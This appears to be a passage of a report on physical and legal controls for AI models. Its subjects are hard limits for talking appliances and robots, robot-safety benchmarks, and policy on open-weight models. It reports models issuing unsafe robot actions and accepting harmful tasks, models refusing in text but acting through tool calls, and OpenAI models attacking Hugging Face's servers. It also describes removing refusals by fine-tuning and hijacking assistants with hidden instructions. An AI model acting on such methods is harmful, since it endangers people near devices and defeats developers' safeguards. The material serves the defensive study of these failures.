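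A credible test needs attackers who are independent of the defence's developers and free to change their approach when it fails. They should try harmless fine-tuning, attacks the defence was not designed for, and combinations such as fine-tuning a model and then giving it the missing information. The researchers should also repeat the runs, use more than one grader, and measure how useful the model is before and after the attack. The TAR model would have looked much better if the researchers had measured only the ability it lost during tampering, because most of the loss occurred earlier, when its developers added the defence.

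It would also help if testers reported how much computing, how much data and how much expertise the least demanding successful attack needs. The *Deep Ignorance* filter looks hard to defeat if an attacker has to create the data, but very easy if he already has it. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether the attackers it is worried about have the data and, if they don't, how soon they are likely to get it.

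## Connecting a model to a physical device

A machine's built-in limits can still work after someone has trained the model never to refuse, but only if the model's output cannot bypass them. To find where to place these limits, a designer has to trace a command from the model's text to the motor or heater it controls.

### From text to motion

A language model produces only text, so other components have to turn that text into physical action. In a voice-controlled microwave, the model's output might include a line such as "start, 30 seconds, full power". A program finds that line and translates it into a command that the oven's controller accepts. The controller, a small computer inside the appliance, then closes a relay, which is a switch operated by a weak electrical signal. Current flows to the magnetron, which generates the microwaves that heat the food. In a robot arm, the controller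 instead drives motors and measures how far each joint has turned.

Developers usually tell the model what form its commands should take. A prompt in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) lists the devices in a house, their current states, the methods the model may use and the permitted values, such as 0 to 100 for a lamp's brightness. The model has to put its instructions inside curly brackets, which makes them easy for a program to find, and return an error code if a device doesn't exist. Enforcing the permitted range in the controller would keep the device within it even if the model ignored the prompt.

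The program between the model and the oven's controller determines which text can have a physical effect. If it responds only to properly marked commands, other text, even a threat, does not operate the oven. A program that searches the whole conversation for the word "start" could turn on the oven when that word appears in an unrelated story.

Some robots use a second model to turn the first model's plan into movement. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google model that plans a task and passes the movements to a vision-language-action model, which converts camera images and instructions into motor control. The second model can therefore carry out a sensible plan incorrectly.

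Even a correct command may not produce the intended movement. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports a trial in which GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, directed a robot to pick up an object. The robot eventually succeeded, but all 26 arm movements stalled short of the target or ran out of time, with a median error of about four degrees. Across 108 requests, the median wait for the model's reply was almost 25 seconds. A robot that has to stop when a hand gets in its way cannot wait that long, so it needs a stopping mechanism that works without the model. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes separate low-level systems for tasks such as avoiding collisions.

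### Why a text filter cannot judge "start"

A filter that reads only the command "start" cannot detect whether a microwave oven contains soup, a fork or a live animal. The word itself gives no grounds for blocking the command, since people use it whenever they heat their lunch. The same filter may block a violent speech that would not have operated any device.

An instruction to pick up a chainsaw and cut off a table leg may be fine for a construction robot demolishing a wooden structure, but not for a robot butler clearing the dining table, as Google DeepMind researchers point out in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025). The wording of a request can also hide the danger completely. In one test in *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the item on the left is a phone, and the instruction is to put the item on the left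 into the water on the right.

For *PromptShield Home* (2026), researchers tested home assistants by acting out 19 scenarios in a home with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. Several scenarios came in pairs that differed in one important fact, such as whether a room was occupied, or whether a person had fallen or was doing yoga. Only three required the assistant to carry out a command, so an assistant that never did anything would look very safe. The researchers therefore measured usefulness separately.

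Asking the user to clarify a request helps only if the request is unclear. *SMH-Bench* (2026), another home-assistant test, instructs the model to act at once if the context points to a single device, function and setting, and otherwise to ask a question. In a kitchen with one microwave, "Start the microwave for two minutes" is clear, so a model following these instructions would start it at once, even if there were a metal dish inside.

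Safety training doesn't fill this gap either. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that models that refuse a request in text do not reliably refuse to carry it out through tool calls. Outsiders can also hijack an assistant by hiding instructions in the material it processes, including audio, which is another reason to put limits outside the model.

### What the door interlocks do

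The safety interlocks on microwave ovens are a good example of such a limit. The US standard, *Microwave ovens* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires at least two of these devices, which prevent the oven from generating microwaves when someone could reach inside. According to *Microwave Ovens*, a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration, the two interlocks must work independently and stop the microwaves the moment the latch releases or the door opens.

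The standard also covers interlocks disabled by people or by failed parts. At least one interlock must be out of reach of fingers and of objects that extend 10 centimetres into the oven's openings. The failure of a single mechanical or electrical component must not disable all the interlocks. If a required interlock fails, a monitor must shut the oven down, and the oven must stay off until someone repairs it.

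These rules protect people from microwaves that escape through an open door, but with the door closed, an oven with perfect interlocks can still run empty, heat a metal dish or cook a potato until it catches fire. It can also heat food enough to injure someone after the microwaves have stopped. UL Standards & Engagement, a US standards organisation, added a requirement for child-resistant doors after doctors reported large numbers of children with severe microwave-related burns. Opening such a door takes two distinct actions, which a small child is less likely to manage.

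Working interlocks would have let Rizzotto's oven start, because he wrote that he opened and closed the door before he told the model he was inside. It is unknown whether the altered oven still had them, since he wrote only that he had swapped its "brain" for his own. Replacing the controller could have affected the door switches, depending on how he wired the new one. The federal standard requires interlocks to survive the manufacturer's prescribed servicing methods, which are unlikely to include installing a hobbyist's computer.

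### Four more controls for the microwave

The designer of a talking microwave could add limits to address hazards that the interlocks don't prevent. The table gives an example of each limit and its likely effect on the events Rizzotto described.

| Control | Example | Step it would have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed-command list | The character's replies can stop the oven or report its status, but cannot start it | The oven switching on, if a reply caused it |
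| Time limit | The controller cuts the power after 30 seconds unless somebody starts it again | None, but the heating would have ended without him |
| Sensor check | The oven starts only if a scale under the turntable detects food | The oven switching on, if it was empty |
| A person's confirmation | Somebody presses a button on the oven before every start | The oven switching on, unless he pressed the button |

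None of these controls would have stopped the model from inviting him into the oven, because the invitation was only speech.

The allowed-command list is harder to design than it looks. Rizzotto could not simply ban "start" because he wanted the oven to work by voice. He could have used two separate routes, sending a fixed spoken phrase from the user straight to the controller and the character's replies only to the loudspeaker. The biography could still have made Magnetron's replies vengeful, but they could not have started the oven. Separate routes would not have helped if the oven started because the system misrecognized Rizzotto's speech, since his speech would still have reached the controller.

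A time limit reduces the damage from a command that gets through every other check. Suppose a 1,000-watt oven puts all its power into a 250-millilitre cup of water at 20°C. After 30 seconds the water is at about 49°C, and after 84 seconds it boils. A 30-second limit would prevent boiling, but it would also be too short to cook a potato. A designer could allow longer times when the user sets them on the oven itself. The limit should apply to the total heating time over several minutes, because otherwise the model could send the same command repeatedly.

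The scale would probably have kept the oven off in Rizzotto's case, since he only pretended to climb in. It is less useful when a person or animal is actually inside, because a scale cannot distinguish a bowl of soup from a kitten of the same weight. A camera might, but someone has to write a program or use another model to interpret the picture, and that can fail too. If the sensor stops working, the oven should stay off.

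Requiring a person to confirm before the oven starts gives someone a chance to look through the door. Confirmation should require a physical button, because an oven with a microphone and a loudspeaker might pick up its own spoken "yes". This protects poorly against someone who is playing along, as Rizzotto was, and he might well have pressed the button for the video. Someone who presses it ten times a day may also stop looking inside.

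### When layers fail together

Adding a second check helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. For two checks, $A$ and $B$, the chance that both fail is

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ fail}) = P(A \text{ fails}) \times P(B \text{ fails} \mid A \text{ fails})$$

The last term is the chance that $B$ fails when $A$ has failed. If each check fails 1 time in 100 and the failures are independent, this term is also 1 in 100, and both checks fail 1 time in 10,000. But if $B$ fails in half of the cases where $A$ does, both fail 1 time in 200, 50 times as often.

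Engineers can estimate this effect by assuming that a share $\beta$ of each check's failures has a common cause. If each check fails with probability $q$, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta q + \bigl((1-\beta)\,q\bigr)^2$$

The first part covers the common cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. The table uses $q = 1/100$.

| Share of failures with a common cause | How often both checks fail |
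|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 925 |
| 50% | About 1 in 200 |
| 100% | 1 in 100 |

A second check should make the oven 100 times safer, but if one failure in ten has a cause that affects both checks, the oven is only about nine times safer. A third check with the same weakness would barely help.

In the talking microwave, the hobbyist's computer is the obvious common cause of failure. If the program that communicates with the model also enforces the allowed-command list, reads the scale and counts the seconds, one crash while the relay is closed can disable all three safeguards. A separate timer in the power circuit would still open the relay. The confirmation button should also have its own wiring, so that the program cannot simulate a press.

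Interlocks have also failed this way. An early FDA notice describes a person exposed to excessive microwaves from an oven that could run with its door open. A bare connector had come loose and become welded to the terminal next to it, which bypassed every safety interlock at once. The interlocks were separate parts, but they all relied on the current taking its intended path. The manufacturer examined more than 2,500 unsold ovens, and the agency concluded the incident was isolated.

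Miswiring can also bypass the interlocks that stop a microwave oven from running with its door open. *Open Door Operation of Microwave Ovens as a Result of Oven Miswiring*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services, recommends putting one interlock on each side of the power line. It also advises manufacturers to analyse every unique design for wires that, if accidentally swapped, would bypass all the interlocks and the monitor. Counting the interlocks would not reveal this weakness, because the number is the same however they are wired.

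A second language model that checks the first one's commands can share less obvious causes of failure with it. If both models get the same blurred photograph, both may miss a fork in it. If they follow the same rules and the rules don't mention forks, both may let it through. Copies of the same model are also likely to make similar mistakes. A weight sensor or a timer has its own faults, but they are much less likely to coincide with a model's errors.

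### Tests in words and pictures

Most early tests of models as robot controllers involved no robot. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024, published in a robotics journal in 2025), Azeem, Hundt and colleagues told four chatbots available in December 2023 that they were controlling a robot and asked each whether 31 harmful tasks were acceptable and feasible.

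| Chatbot | Harmful tasks rated acceptable | Harmful tasks rated feasible |
|---|---|---|
| HuggingChat, running Llama 2 | 10 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5 | 8 | 17 |
| Gemini | 3 | 7 |
| Copilot | 1 | 4 |

All four chatbots accepted the task of taking away a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or a cane. The wording of a task greatly affected whether they accepted it. All of them rejected "sexual predation", but two accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. A filter for forbidden terms would also allow that instruction.

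Azeem and colleagues consider a robot unsafe if the model fails even once, much as engineers would ground an aircraft after one critical part failed in a small test. That standard is reasonable for deciding whether to allow a general-purpose robot in a home. It is less useful for comparing models, especially because the main assessment was run only once. The feasibility column is also weaker evidence than the other column, because a model can correctly judge that a crime is possible without agreeing to help. The chatbots are now very old, so their results are a poor guide to current models.

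Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether a model can recognise undesirable instructions. Sermanet and colleagues built it from hospital injury reports and from photographs taken by robots and people doing everyday tasks. They had models add hazards to the photographs and write instructions to go with them. The best agreement with human judgments, 84.3%, came from putting a written list of safety rules, or constitution, in the prompt. Automatically revising one constitution raised agreement from 68.7% to 80.6%.

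In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 319 written scenarios, 287 short videos and 164 images. The three best models identified the likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average, but the top score for judging whether an action would make the injury more or less likely was only 74%. GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40% lower on video than on text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27% lower.

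For the images, the researchers described a robot's physical limits and asked the model to point to suitable objects. For example, the model had to identify which objects a robot could lift safely if its limit was 20 kilograms. The models broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. These failures are a good reason to put a weight limit in the robot's controller, where no model has to interpret it. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost less accuracy on video than the other models, but Google's models had generated the scenarios and videos, which might have given it an advantage.

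In July 2026 Google DeepMind introduced a third version, ASIMOV-Agentic. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes it as a test of whether a planning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu report that the new planning model stopped a humanoid robot when someone was nearby and let it resume once the area was clear. Yet the terms in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) forbid customers from using the model for safety-critical work, including any use where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Google evidently doesn't want customers to rely on the model as their main protection.

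Other research suggests that recognising hazards has not been enough. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SafeAgentBench, a 2024 test in which the most cautious of eight systems rejected only 10% of openly hazardous tasks. Newer models do much better on comparable tasks.

### Tests on real robots

Tests on physical machines have started to show what these errors lead to. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) let GPT-6 Astra control real robots but stopped the official test after the model repeatedly issued unsafe or physically unreasonable actions. Some of these actions damaged the hardware, though nobody was hurt. The surviving trials are a selective sample, so they do not show how often such actions would occur, but they suggest that the model understood its tasks better than it could carry them out safely.

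Zhu and colleagues ran a more systematic comparison, with 92 tasks in simulation and 13 on a physical robot arm. The tasks included carrying a drink near a laptop, handing someone a knife, and stopping when a cat jumped into the target basket. People judged each result, counting potential harm, such as moving a knife over a person's hand, as well as actual damage.

The researchers then added a safety system called LEASH. A separate, faster model examined the instruction and current camera images and scored how safe the request was. It repeated this check before each movement and before the arm opened its gripper or poured something. If the instruction scored too low, the task ended. If a later movement or operation scored too low, the program blocked it, and the planning model had to choose another action or stop. Each approval covered only one task, movement or operation. The table gives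 the number of harmful results in the 13 physical tasks.

| Model controlling the arm | Harmful results without LEASH | Harmful results with LEASH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10 | 5 |

These commercial models had their safety training in place, but even the best of them needed safeguards beyond it. The improvement is large, but each model attempted each task only once with LEASH and once without. A system that causes harm 20% of the time would still get through 13 independent tasks without causing any about once in 18 attempts. The simulation is more informative because each model made 276 runs. GPT-6 Astra's harm rate fell from 11.2% to zero, while Gemini 4 Argon's fell only from 9.1% to 5.8%, partly because it sometimes seemed not to follow the safety rules.

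LEASH also gave the planning model the same written safety policy that the checking model used, so some of the improvement may come from the extra instructions rather than the checks. Because of the cost, the researchers did not test each part separately, but in their simulation records the first check blocked about half of the unsafe goals and the planning models refused the rest. The stages also share the policy and camera images, so a hazard that neither reveals could get past all of them.

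The checks added less than 2% to the average running time in simulation for the two models the researchers measured. The checks worked less well when a model moved the arm clumsily. Grok 4.7 hit the table and the wrist camera, and some of the harm it caused came from unstable movement rather than bad decisions. A force limit in the arm's controller might help more with such errors than another check on whether the task is acceptable.

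Caution also kept models from finishing some tasks. With LEASH, the four best models each completed 11 of the 13 physical tasks safely but never completed the other two: moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined tasks that involved people. Refusing to pass a knife is harmless, but owners may be tempted to turn off the checks if a kitchen robot stops whenever someone is nearby.

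*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), an overview of the field, found tests of timely intervention in simulation and video, but none that measured the full delay on a real robot between a hazard appearing and the robot stopping. Without that measurement, a high score for noticing a hand does not establish that the robot would stop before touching it.

### The voice-controlled gun mount

Device controls protect mainly against mistakes, because whoever builds a machine can leave them out. In January 2025 the press reported on an engineer, known online as STS 3D, who had connected a motorised rifle mount to OpenAI's Realtime API, a service for spoken conversation with a model. *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* (Tangermann) describes a video in which the engineer reported an attack from the front left and front right and told the system to respond. The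 rifle turned and fired what appeared to be blanks at the nearby walls.

The spoken orders had to pass through OpenAI's servers because its model interpreted them. The servers could have stored the audio, the model's replies and the account that sent the requests. Those records would not have shown whether the rifle held blanks or who was standing in front of it. The video provided much of that context, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* reports that the video had gone viral on Reddit. OpenAI told Tangermann that it had "proactively identified" the violation but did not say how. It might have noticed the requests, the video or both.

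OpenAI said it had told the developer to stop before Tangermann contacted the company, and Slashdot (2025) had published an excerpt of his article by 9 January. None of the reports establishes how long the mount had been in use by then. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks developer who linked ChatGPT to weapons system*, OpenAI revoked the developer's API access. Its policies prohibited using the service to develop or use weapons, or to automate certain systems that can affect personal safety.

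Closing the account stopped the mount from using OpenAI's model, but the engineer kept the rifle, the motors and the aiming software. A mechanical lock on the trigger would have made an accidental shot less likely, but he could have removed it.

If the engineer had run a model on his own computer, even one of OpenAI's open-weight releases, OpenAI would have received no requests and had no access to revoke. The video could still have alerted the company, but only somebody with authority over him or his equipment could have stopped him.

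Models that control robots are starting to run locally because a robot may need to react without waiting for a server or to work without an internet connection. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes one such model, which the company currently supplies only to selected trusted testers. Choosing who gets a copy is a form of account control applied before delivery, and it depends on the testers not sharing the model.

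## What laws and release policies can reach

Laws can apply to the developer that trains a model, the person who alters it, the site that hosts it, the business that uses it and the maker of any machine it controls. Regulators can fine or sue any of them after copies of the model have spread, but they cannot get the copies back. Rules about the weights themselves therefore have to take effect before release, while rules about businesses and machines can still work afterwards.

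### Developers under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act normally requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the models, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training text. Providers of open models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights and basic information about the design, and if the licence lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. The European Commission interprets this exemption narrowly in its July 2025 guidelines, excluding licences that forbid commercial use or require very large companies to ask permission.

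The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Whether or not the weights are open, the provider of such a model must test it, including with simulated attacks, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

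The Commission can also require a provider to withdraw or recall a model. That stops people from using a model that runs only on the provider's servers, but they can keep using copies they have downloaded. For open models, the Act is therefore useful mainly because it requires testing before release. Whether a developer does that testing depends on whether it cares about a European fine, and a developer with no European customers may not.

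Other countries have different rules. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight models in the EU, the United States, China and the United Kingdom, found large differences in safety practices and no commonly adopted standards.

### Developers in the United States

The United States has no comparable federal law. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The test covers only hacking, so a model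 with dangerous biological capabilities could fall outside it.

The order does not mention open weights, but the framework officials drew up under it apparently excludes open-weight models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered model as closed-source, and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, also reported an exemption. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work* objected that open-weight models arguably pose the greatest risks. On 12 August WIRED reported, citing the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, that the White House planned to include open-weight models once they matched the best closed ones. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the government still had not published the framework, so it is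 hard to check whether they are now included.

The government has also pressured developers outside the framework. In June, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol model to partners approved by the administration, and Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline days after releasing them to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. Both companies could comply only because they had not published the models' weights.

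In September six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and does not appear to cover the rest of the industry. The signatories later agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

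Some states, including California and New York, have gone further and passed laws on the most advanced models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and all covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state. The law does not exempt open-weight models. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. The public learns more about a release under these laws, but neither state gains the power to approve it.

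### Bills in Congress

Several bills would give the federal government such a power, though Congress had passed none of them by the start of December 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk". An order issued before release could keep the weights from getting out, but one issued a month after release would achieve much less.

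The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot shut down copies that others have downloaded. Depending on how Congress defines covered systems, the bill could either not apply to those copies or make it illegal to release the weights of any covered model.

Congress is also divided over whether federal law should override state AI laws. A Senate draft would override them and create a duty of care for AI companies (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A Democratic rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would override only state laws that are less strict (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats won majorities in both houses in November, which improves the prospects of the Democratic rewrite, but Trump can still veto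 it.

Other legislators want more open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of their Chinese competitors. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open weights (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

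### The person who fine-tunes

Under the AI Act, someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become a provider too. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computing used to train the original model. Anyone whose modification uses more than that takes on a provider's duties for the change, such as documenting it and summarising the new training text.

A common estimate of training compute, $C$, in arithmetic operations is

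$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of tokens in training. Suppose someone fine-tunes an 8-billion-weight model on 50,000 tokens, about 100 examples of 500 tokens each. If the original model learned from 15 trillion tokens, the figures are as follows.

| Quantity | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) | 7.2 × 10²³ |
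| Threshold for becoming a provider | One third of the original | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Fine-tuning | 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 50,000 | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ |

The fine-tuning takes one hundred-millionth of the computing that would make this person a provider. A processor that performs 40 trillion useful operations a second would finish it in a minute. Reaching the threshold would take 5 trillion tokens of training text. Yet in 2023 tests by Qi and colleagues, 100 openly harmful examples were enough to remove most of Llama-2's refusals, and abliteration needs no new training text.

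The Commission could not fix this by lowering the threshold. If a veterinary practice's 3,000 past replies average 200 tokens, fine-tuning the same model on them takes 2.9 × 10¹⁶ operations, 12 times as many as fine-tuning it on the 100 harmful examples. Any compute threshold low enough to cover the harmful fine-tuning would also cover the practice's. The one-third rule makes more sense as a way to identify companies that have practically built a new model, and is unlikely to show whether someone has removed the refusals.

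Other laws depend on what the person did. EU data-protection law exempts purely personal activities, so a woman who trains a model on her family's messages and keeps it on her laptop is probably exempt. If she posts the weights for anyone to download, she probably loses the exemption, and her sister could demand that she delete the sister's data. That would not remove copies that strangers had already made.

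In the United States, Senator Mark Warner has proposed the SAFE AI Act, which would prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls. The ban could remove popular tools from American websites and so stop people who don't know how to write their own. However, security researchers use similar software to test defences, so the ban's effect would depend heavily on how the law established what a tool was "meant" to do. The ban would not affect altered models already online. The developer of one removal tool told NPR, in the report carried by WXXI News, that he was preparing to keep it available if platforms took down altered models.

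### Hosts and deployers

The Commission's guidelines treat the company that develops and uploads a model as its provider, not the site that stores the file. The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires a European host to let people report illegal content, and the host can become liable if it knowingly leaves such content up. But a model that never refuses requests is not generally illegal in itself. American law broadly protects websites from liability for what their users post, though it is unclear how far this protection extends to model weights. The federal Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, but not the models that generate them. For now, whether a host removes such a model depends mostly on the host's own rules.

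A host is easier to regulate than thousands of anonymous uploaders, because it has an address, staff and something to lose. A court can order it to delete a file from its site within days, but copies people have already downloaded will remain.

Businesses that deploy a model are also easy to find, because they want customers. The AI Act will impose its heaviest duties, including human oversight and monitoring, on those using AI for high-risk purposes such as recruitment or credit scoring. A veterinary practice's chatbot usually would not count as high-risk. The practice would have to make sure clients know they are dealing with a machine, but the Act would not require it to test whether fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals.

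Ordinary liability law covers some of this gap. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal did not need to know which model the airline used or who had trained it. Two American bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let people hacked by AI agents sue the agents' operators and developers.

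Criminals who use a model privately have no customers to protect and will not comply voluntarily. The June executive order directs the attorney general to prioritise enforcing existing laws against hacking and fraud when someone uses AI to break them. Those laws apply whether the offender used a closed model, an altered copy or no model at all, but prosecutors normally get involved only after an attack or an attempt.

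### Device makers

Laws are easiest to enforce against makers of connected devices, because they sell physical goods. Customs officers can stop a shipment, and a manufacturer can recall a batch of ovens. The US government recently banned imports of foreign-made humanoid robots, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*. Keeping the weights of a foreign robot's model out of the country would be much harder.

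The EU's General Product Safety Regulation requires consumer products to be safe, and safety assessments must consider the effects of connecting a product to others and of any functions that learn. More specific safety laws apply to many electrical appliances. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of products with software to report flaws that attackers are exploiting. From December 2027, they must also design these products to be secure and provide updates, normally for at least five years. The United Kingdom bans easily guessed default passwords on consumer devices.

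Cybersecurity rules help if a stranger takes over a connected oven. They help less if the harmful command comes from a model the owner connected, because the model has permission to send it. The device controls that would stop such a command, like a time limit or a start button, fall mainly under product safety rules.

Neither type of rule restricts hobbyists much. Under the General Product Safety Regulation, a person who substantially modifies a product can take on a manufacturer's duties, but a consumer who modifies it for his own use does not. If Rizzotto had lived in Europe under these rules, he could have rebuilt his microwave without being treated as a manufacturer, but if he had started selling talking microwaves, he would have had to show that they were safe.

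### The dispute over open weights

The American debate about open weights intensified in July 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 had come close to leading American models on some measures, and officials accused the company of improperly training on the output of American models. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that the Treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions. On 24 July, companies including Nvidia and Microsoft published an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later, by which time 77 organisations had signed, according to PPC Land.

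The letter, hosted by Microsoft, argues that open weights benefit businesses economically by letting them choose a cheap model for routine work, keep their data and avoid dependence on one supplier. It also argues that open weights improve safety because many outside researchers can find flaws, while a few closed providers would be single points of failure. The signatories want protections tied to demonstrated harms.

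The economic argument has good support. A congressional report discussed in Uren (2026), *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones through an API. In August, 60% of American token requests on the routing service OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter compares prices, so its customers are probably unusually keen to save money, and that share may not apply to the whole market. But the figures also exclude private use of downloaded models.

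In his reply, published by Anthropic, Amodei agrees with much of this and denies that the company has ever sought a ban. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop criminals. He wants mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, for hacking, biological and alignment risks, with weaker models exempt. He rejects the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years.

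Both sides have commercial interests. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and critics including the former White House adviser David Sacks accuse it of trying to hamper Chinese competitors. Many of the letter's signatories profit from open models, though OpenAI and Google, whose leading models are closed, also signed.

Hugging Face's experience after the July attack on its servers is the best evidence for the defenders' side. The Indian Express article *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* reports that when closed models refused to help with its investigation, Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The attack came from OpenAI's closed models, which were running in a test without their usual safeguards. This also supports the letter's warning that closed systems can fail.

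The case is weaker as an argument for releasing every model. GLM 5.2 was useful because it was already available and did not refuse, not because it was the most capable model. A provider that had verified Hugging Face's identity could have given it access to a closed model with fewer restrictions. But they would have had to arrange this before the attack, and a small company might never have thought to do so.

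*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Stephen Casper and three co-authors, Belfer Center, October 2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might each contribute to a hacking, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine predictions that events could prove wrong. Including distributors is useful because the July argument was mostly about whether developers should release models at all. Checking the predictions is also a better way to settle the matter than waiting for "demonstrated" harm, since a single biological attack could kill a great many people.

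### Marginal risk

Much of the disagreement is about marginal risk, the harm that a release adds to what people can already do:

$$\Delta R = R_{\text{with release}} - R_{\text{without release}}$$

Suppose 50 people a year succeed at a certain fraud using search engines and existing models. If a new open-weight model would raise this to 60, its marginal risk is ten successful frauds a year. If another developer would publish an equally capable model four months later anyway, the release adds only three or four frauds in total. And if the model helps banks prevent 15 frauds a year that they would otherwise miss, the release reduces fraud overall. The letter's signatories expect releases to reduce harm overall, as in this last case. Amodei thinks a net increase in harm is at least as likely, particularly in biology.

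When the government's directive forced Anthropic to take down Fable 5, the security expert Alex Stamos argued that the model posed no marginal risk. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on the model and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. If he was right, users lost access to Fable for two weeks and nobody was safer as a result. Stamos's employer, Corridor, sells AI security and later signed the July letter.

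Because the baseline for marginal risk keeps changing, the researchers who tested gpt-oss advised developers to consider the absolute level of risk as well. Policymakers need to do the same, especially for harms that society could not repair.

When thousands of altered models are online, deleting one prevents very little harm unless it is much more capable than the rest. Hosts would do better to concentrate on the few that offer something the others do not.

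### Comparing the policies

Five policies come up repeatedly in these debates. With staged release, a developer offers a model through its own servers first and publishes the weights later, if at all. A capability limit forbids publishing a model's weights if tests show it is too dangerous. Under verified access, people must prove who they are, and perhaps why they want a model, before they get it. Host duties would make platforms that host models test, label or remove them. Deployer liability makes businesses pay for harm their systems cause.

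The table compares their likely effects on a customer who accidentally weakens a model's safeguards, a business that deploys a model carelessly, and a person who intends harm.

| Policy | Accidental weakening | Careless deployment | Deliberate misuse | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Little effect | Helps if the developer fixes faults before publishing | Delays it | People who need to run the model privately have to wait |
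| Capability limit | Does not prevent it, but limits the possible harm | The same | Stops misuse of that model's weights, but not of rival models | Users lose the strongest open models and may pay more for closed ones |
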